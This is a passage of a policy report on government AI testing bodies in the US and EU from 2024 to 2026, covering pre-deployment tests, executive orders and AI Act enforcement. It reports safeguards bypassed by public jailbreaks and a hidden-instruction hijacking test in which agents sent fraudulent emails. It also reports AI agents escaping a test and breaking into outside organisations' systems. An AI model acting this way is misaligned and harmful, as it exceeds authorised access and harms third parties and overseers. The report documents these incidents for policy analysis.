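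The group had a stronger case on safeguards. The American institute found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British institute could also get past them routinely. Both reported their findings to Anthropic before the release, which went ahead. They pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that companies can have additional protections against misuse. They mentioned no changes by Anthropic in response in their summary. The test is therefore good evidence that the two governments could examine a frontier model, but not that their findings affected its release.

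The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They said they had spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and that they expected users to find better ways of getting results from the model. They also acknowledged that they had adapted their agent software mainly to Anthropic's models, which made comparisons with OpenAI's less reliable.

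### Help from the security agencies

The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way and published the results on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the hacking challenges used by the American institute, while the best of the other models solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had solved. The testers received an early version that differed somewhat from the public one. It had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for release.

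The institutes made at least one mistake in publishing the results. Their summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks as 36%, while the technical report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), gives it as 46%. The best other model scored 46%, so o1 was either clearly behind it or level with it, depending on which figure is right. OpenAI mentioned that the tests had taken place but left the institutes' results out of its own safety report on o1.

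This time, the American institute had help from other parts of the government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department had turned this kind of cooperation into a formal group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The institute chaired it, and its members came from agencies including the Defense and Energy departments. The taskforce was sensible given the $10 million budget, because it let the institute draw on specialists whom other agencies already paid.

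### Hiring AI specialists for the rest of the government

Biden's order also started a hiring drive across the federal government, the "AI Talent Surge". The totals rose quickly:

- more than 172 hires by the end of March 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024)
- more than 200 by 26 July, according to Government Executive (2024)
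- more than 250 in the first year, according to OPM (2024), the government's personnel office

The aim was to reach at least 500 by the end of September 2025. The Defense Department had separate plans for more than 9,000 people by the same date.

The task force counted "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included data scientists and software engineers but also product managers, lawyers and recruiters. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* calls these people "experts", which is too strong because many could not have tested a model, though all of them may have been useful.

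The task force said the hires would use AI in public services, make and enforce policy on AI, and support research. It didn't break down its totals by purpose, so these figures don't show how many people joined to assess AI rather than to use it. Its most detailed example was a corps of 50 people at the Department of Homeland Security, who would use AI in areas such as air travel, border security and the fight against child abuse.

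Officials made hiring easier in ways similar to Britain's approach for its institute. Agencies could skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for certain technical jobs, and about 30% of AI job adverts used this exception. They could also appoint temporary staff for up to four years. The task force admitted that the government couldn't match private pay, and asked Congress for higher pay limits.

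Equipment was another problem. The task force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The survey was small, but it suggests that new recruits with the right skills might have lacked the tools to use them.

### An institute without a law

Congress had not created the institute, and Biden's order had given tasks to NIST without mentioning a new body. In 2024, members of both parties introduced bills to give the institute a basis in law, and that October more than 60 companies, universities and other groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to pass one before the end of the year. Congress didn't, and by February 2025 one of the sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, was planning to try again with a new name for the institute, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government*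 (2025).

The companies' support is some evidence against the claim that the institute burdened industry. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Fortune that abolishing it "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive". Companies had their own reasons to like a government tester that could not stop a release. But they could also have ignored it, and two leading developers let it examine their models and publish embarrassing results about safeguards.

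Within 14 months, and on a small budget, the institute went from an announcement to two published tests of frontier models. Most of that progress depended on an administration that wanted the work done. By February 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order that gave the institute much of its work, and most of the staff were new enough to still be on probation, which made them easy to fire.

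## The United States in 2025 and 2026: the testing centre renamed, restricted and drawn towards the White House

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs or share their safety test results. The institute at NIST survived because the commerce secretary had set it up, and the next secretary could keep it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued.

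Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in early February 2025, a few days before Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Paul Christiano was head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises the centre, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, so the government is taking advice from someone with responsibilities at a developer it tests.

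It is hard to tell how much expertise the centre lost below that level. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, mentions departures but gives no number.

### A new name and a different emphasis

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Lutnick told the centre to be AI companies' main government contact for testing, and to run unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. He also wanted it to compare American models with foreign ones, and to check the latter for security flaws and foreign influence.

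Much of this was the institute's old work with more attention to China. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, said at a hearing in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the hearing that the centre should focus on what NIST does well, by which he meant standards.

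The choice between standards and evaluations affects what kind of staff the centre needs. With help from its consortium, NIST could write good standards for how companies test for a danger, but it needs its own testers to evaluate whether a particular model poses that danger.

### The test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised American companies in January 2025 by performing well at a low price. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the testers could run its models on their own servers without asking the company.

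In one test, testers gave each model an ordinary task to carry out as an agent and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions, for example by sending fraudulent emails in a simulated environment. In another test, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

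Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack and said it contained no evidence of spyware, hidden access or user data leaving for China. He was right that a model can be easy to trick without being built to spy. The comparison also favoured companies that keep their weights private, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. But gpt-oss is also free to download, and a business choosing an agent to read its email would want to know how easily a stranger could take it over.

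The objection is stronger against Lutnick's use of the report than against the measurements. A testing body whose minister promotes American products will face suspicion when it finds them better. Its best answer is to publish its methods and figures so that critics can check them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

### Two directors in a few months

In April 2026 the centre hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director, and the White House asked him to resign within days. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press also reported the dismissal, but the explanation comes from unnamed officials.

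If the explanation is right, the White House made the job much harder to fill, because many of the best candidates have worked for an AI developer and any developer can come into conflict with a president.

The next director, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and in the White House science office. The Commerce Department confirmed that he resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* gives no reason for the resignation. In November, Raman was still running NIST while leading the centre, which has to negotiate access with some of the world's richest companies.

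### The order of 2 June

By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and the administration was struggling to keep to its hands-off approach. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing such models, then cancelled the ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said publicly that he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

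He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a form of government testing in several steps.

- Within 60 days, the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to create classified benchmarks for measuring how good a model is at hacking. They had to consult NIST and White House officials.
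- They were also to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides which models meet it, after consulting other security agencies and the White House.
- Developers can discuss a model with the government while they are still building it, to find out whether it will be covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90.
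- The government and the developer can also choose partners, such as operators of important infrastructure, to get early access and strengthen their defences.

A separate body under the Treasury was to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Finding that a model can break into a widely used program does little good unless someone fixes the program.

Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but the order forbids officials from reading it as permission to require a licence or approval before release. A developer can therefore refuse access and release its model anyway, or give access and ignore the results. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing" to protect Americans. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary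 nature a fiction and thought officials could use such an open-ended text to control much more than security.

Both could be right about different companies. A developer that sells to the Pentagon may feel it can't refuse an invitation from the NSA, while one with no government contracts has little to lose by refusing. The order is also narrower than Biden's, because its threshold concerns only hacking. A model unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

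CAISI had been the government's main tester of unreleased models, but under the new system its parent agency, NIST, was one of several bodies to be consulted on the benchmarks. Lennett's account of the order does not list NIST among those consulted on which models to designate. The Wall Street Journal reported that a national security memo from the same week also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

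### The end of the public reports

About a week after the order, the same newspaper reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Its sources, unnamed "people familiar with the matter", also said that in May the White House had made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied this in her published statement, but praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

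The same sources described a disagreement inside the government. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had wanted model testing to put more emphasis on security. Other officials were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to get more money and responsibility. Its support is somewhat more credible because CAISI had published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, but a company may also prefer a small, familiar civilian tester to an unfamiliar intelligence agency.

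CAISI continued to test models for other parts of government. If the halt in publishing was meant to last only until the new benchmarks were ready, it should have ended around the start of August, when the 60 days ran out. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing. The halt is well established, but the account of who ordered it and why depends on anonymous sources.

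### What secrecy gains and loses

Classified testing has advantages. NSA staff know which methods foreign hackers use and which American systems are weak, so they can build more realistic tests than a civilian agency without that information. The American institute had already relied on the NSA's help when it tested o1 in 2024. A detailed public report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers. Secrecy also keeps benchmark questions out of training data.

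When reports are classified, the government loses outside criticism. Anyone could spot the conflicting o1 scores that the British and American institutes published in 2024, but a similar mistake in a classified report might go unnoticed unless one of the few people allowed to read it checked. Under the June order, outsiders also can't see whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly or applies it equally to every company.

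Other defenders lose information too. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share findings with universities, companies and the public. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies took over. A hospital or a bank that wants to know how well a new AI agent resists hijacking can't read a classified assessment. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even when they book a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Work on better testing methods would help every developer if it were public, and little of it needs to be secret.

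The NSA also has a divided interest, since it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it learns that a model can find unknown flaws in software, it may have reasons to keep some of those flaws for its own use. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they thought security officials could call a model risky and delay its release.

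Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, raised a broader objection, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security pushes aside the effects of models on consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order is evidence for his point, because a test of hacking skill will not reveal any of those problems.

CAISI could have reported how often an attack worked without publishing its technical details, much as the British institute releases some results and keeps others secret.

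### Closer to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute and puts no duties on companies. By the next day, NIST had retitled its web page on AI. Within two weeks CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in three years.

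The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA carried a Reuters summary of the report on 12 October. An unnamed White House official cited by The Information said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time the White House removed the centre's director.

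Two former officials, who also asked not to be named, gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, in which the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Both reports describe CAISI moving closer to the White House, but nobody in the administration had publicly confirmed the details.

Critics fear that political staff will soften or hide findings that embarrass technology companies, or treat companies better or worse depending on their relations with the president. They can point to the director who lost his job and the deleted announcement. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope for such bodies is that "nonpartisan or bipartisan" experts can serve the public. Testers need to be able to report serious flaws in a favoured company's model without risking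 their jobs.

Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. In the Commerce Department, it was a small unit with a $10 million budget, and the officials who decided AI policy could leave it out of important documents. Kratsios and Cairncross can take a test result to the president. There are also signs that the White House values testing. For example, it reportedly asked that American officials test new models before the British institute does.

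So far, the evidence favours the critics. If Kratsios and Cairncross have helped to run the centre since April, their tenure includes the halt to publication and months without a permanent head. The budget has not grown either. But working near a head of government doesn't by itself make a testing body less open. The British institute's directors published their warning to Burnham four months after the institute moved into his office. The American centre's independence depended mostly on NIST's habits, and no law protected it from a White House that wanted to change them.

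### An accord on self-policing

On the day he changed the official name for AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. The accord followed several cases in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor. A committee of the company's board will review whether it has kept its commitments.

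The law firm thought the administration had apparently reversed direction since June, when Trump ordered officials to examine frontier models before release. The two policies could work together, with the NSA testing for hacking skills and auditors checking a company's internal controls. But in every layer of the accord, the people who check a company are its own employees or outsiders it pays. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also encouraged to set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

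Auditors can do useful work without government backing, as financial auditors do, but financial auditors follow published standards and can lose their licences. The accord's auditors have no such standards yet, and NIST would be well suited to write them. Arnold & Porter noted that voluntary promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, so the accord may matter more in court than its wording suggests.

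The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed that by the end of 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they plan to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

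In the same statement, the White House repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but NIST's experts have traditionally supported technical claims of this kind with published work, and without such work the public has to take the claim on trust.

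### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the stock market regulator. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and the defence secretary are members, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

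The group held its first meeting and adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, so its report should arrive in February 2027. According to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, the group asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Sacks, who helped to stop the May draft, serves on that council.

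The Force also told developers to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. No law gave it the power to enforce this. According to press accounts of the charter, the group will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. That would restore something like the reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025, though it would cover past incidents rather than training plans.

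The Force has far more political power than CAISI has ever had, but its leaders are senior officials who also run large agencies. They can order a test or act on its results, but others have to do the testing. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but that ensuring safety also requires working with the government. If he is right, the Force will need people who can tell whether companies' accounts of an incident are complete.

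Other coordinating bodies have followed, including the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November. It will organise investigations of AI-related crime and work with Clayton's group. The law firm Bracewell describes its duties in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Democrats in Congress doubt that task forces are enough. Representative Lori Trahan said the administration lacked a lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

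### Attempts to put the centre into law

Members of both parties have tried to give the testing centre that authority. In February 2026, four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a legal basis and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further.

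Obernolte and Trahan published a much larger draft bill on 4 June, two days after Trump's order. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years and require large developers to report critical safety incidents. It would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, which makes it more controversial than a bill about the centre alone.

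Three weeks later, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill that deals only with the centre. It would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the most that Congress had provided for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says that Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed amendments to allow $100 million and to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

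A law of this kind would mean that a president could no longer abolish the centre or replace its mission by issuing a press release. It would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026, because the White House could still remove a director or keep test results secret unless Congress also wrote rules on appointments and publication. The sums in the bills are only permission to spend, and Congress decides separately each year how much money to provide. It closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by withholding funding.

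## The European Union: expertise attached to legal powers

The European Union wrote its AI law before hiring the experts needed to enforce it, while British ministers hired AI researchers in 2023 and still had no AI law three years later. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from developers, test their models and, in an extreme case, take a model off the market. The Commission needed people who understood the models well enough to use these powers, and it hired them slowly.

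### How general-purpose models came into the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, drawing partly on its High-Level Expert Group's work. Its officials sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. Software for choosing between job applicants was high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would have to meet almost none. This works for a product with one purpose, but the proposal had no rules for models like GPT-3, which a customer could use both to write a job advert and to rank the applicants.

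National governments began to fill the gap before ChatGPT existed. French diplomats, who chaired the talks between member states in the first half of 2022, drafted duties for general-purpose AI. On 6 December 2022, ministers agreed that some of the requirements for high-risk systems should apply to it. ChatGPT had been available for six days, so it can't have been the reason. ChatGPT probably did influence the European Parliament, which in June 2023 voted for much more detailed duties that would have required developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models and to disclose what copyrighted material they had used for training.

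By October 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on rules that would be strictest for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, whose developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. All three governments had taken part in the Bletchley session on safety testing earlier that month. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies, lobbied against the stricter rules. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

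The three governments' worry was reasonable, because the same paperwork costs a start-up a far larger share of its income than it costs Google. But if the law covers only uses of a model, the burden falls on the hospital or employer that builds something on it, which can neither inspect the training data nor fix the model. On 8 December, after three days of talks, the negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

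### What a developer has to do

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a developer's basic duties are to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material.

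Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, and probably low enough to cover GPT-4.

A developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold, but can still argue that the model is harmless. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this group because of its size, training data or number of users. A compute threshold is practical for a regulator with few testers, since anyone with the training records can calculate how much compute a model used. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability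 out of the same number of operations.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the dangers it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who give their models away are excused from some of the basic duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice

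The AI Act describes these duties in a few general sentences. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote a more detailed Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. These developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that standard, and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. In most cases, they must also bring in outside evaluators.

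Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are compulsory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted 27 signatories by mid-September 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the law. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they can expect more questions.

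The code makes the European duties much more specific than anything the companies promised at Bletchley or the White House, but the companies still make many of the important judgements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that a developer decides what "safe" means, which test result settles a question and when to stop testing, but doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that every developer would have to fill in, though it wouldn't require them to choose in a particular way. The list would cost little and let officials compare companies, but they would need experts of their own to judge whether a given choice was a good one.

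### Hiring under Brussels rules

The EU's first specialists of this kind worked on social media. On 18 April 2023, six days before Rishi Sunak announced his taskforce, the Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville. Its scientists examine the software that large platforms and search engines use to choose what people see, and help enforce another law, the Digital Services Act. Like NIST's face-recognition team, they had expertise in systems other than frontier models.

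The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". Much of their work aims to get Europeans to use more AI, and most of the office does not test models. The AI Safety unit supervises the most powerful models.

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU was technically able to enforce its rules. She added that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*.

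Journalists reported slightly fewer people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36, and Politico gave 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 "additional" people, but this is so close to the other figures that it was probably the whole unit, not extra staff.

The office has missed its own staffing target. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Critics think even 160 is too few. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and eight think tanks made a similar request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36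 úředníků* (2026). The safety unit alone would have to grow about fourfold to reach 160.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year. Low taxes for EU staff raise their take-home pay, but the Commission has rigid pay scales and no allowance comparable to the one that can nearly double a British researcher's salary. It also requires its staff to be EU citizens and informally tries to balance nationalities, while the British institute can hire almost anyone for technical jobs. Applications take months, and some candidates accept other offers while they wait. In August 2025 the British institute had about 90 technical staff. At least two people had left the AI Office to join it that year.

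The Commission had even more trouble filling senior posts. According to a Politico report relayed in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole AI Office, also ran the unit. The new head, Matthieu Delescluse, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, around the start of enforcement in August 2026.

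The unit does have expertise. Its first employee, Jan Brauner, was an AI researcher at Oxford. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. In 2025 the AI Office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside specialists to build and run tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Sixty outside experts

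The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was appointed. Every EU country has at least one member, no country has more than three, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU and its close partners, such as Norway. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. Their expertise is much broader than that of the seven advisers whom Ian Hogarth had to defend before the House of Lords in 2023.

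The panel can do more than advise. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, a simple majority can issue a "qualified alert". The alert must name the developer and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission can then demand information, test the model or require changes. One-third of the members can also ask the Commission to send a developer questions, but the AI Office may refuse.

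An alert lets scientists formally warn officials about a danger the officials might prefer to ignore, a power none of the British advisers had. The Commission doesn't have to act on it. The scientists also have other jobs and see only what is public or what the Commission passes on, so they may be slow to notice a problem inside a company. They must have no conflicts of interest with AI developers and must publish a declaration of interests. These rules address the complaints journalists made about the British taskforce, but they also exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

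### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the powers as a series of steps.

1. Officials can require a developer to hand over technical documents, test reports and other information.
2. If that isn't enough, or if the scientific panel has issued an alert, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer has to provide access, if necessary including source code.
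3. If they find a breach or a serious systemic risk, they can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the second and third steps, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. The EU has long settled competition cases this way, and the approach suits an office with few staff because it avoids years of litigation. But a company can offer something vague, and only officials who understand the technology will notice.

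The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's 7% maximum is for banned uses of AI. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, while the maximum for a company with a turnover of €300 billion is €9 billion. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is slightly above that level. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, about a tenth of that maximum, under a competition law for digital markets.

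Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% limit on fines for refusing information or access as for other breaches, and Politico reported this too. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% or €7.5 million. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might accept a small fine to keep testers out.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler was in a good position to know because his firm represents developers.

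The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, officials asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks. Officials called each letter a "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought understated its significance. The Commission can fine developers that send false or incomplete answers.

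In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also said the Commission could recall a model if necessary. By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

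It is uncertain whether the law covers what happened. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times reported that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The legislators wanted to leave research alone and probably assumed that a model in a laboratory could not harm outsiders. The Commission has some room to argue that the Act applies. One of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol, and a company cannot as easily claim that everything it does with a model is research if the model is already on sale in Europe. Developers also have to keep their models secure and report serious incidents. But if the exemption holds, the EU's strongest legal powers begin only after the stage when British and American testers hope to find problems.

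### Access with a law and without one

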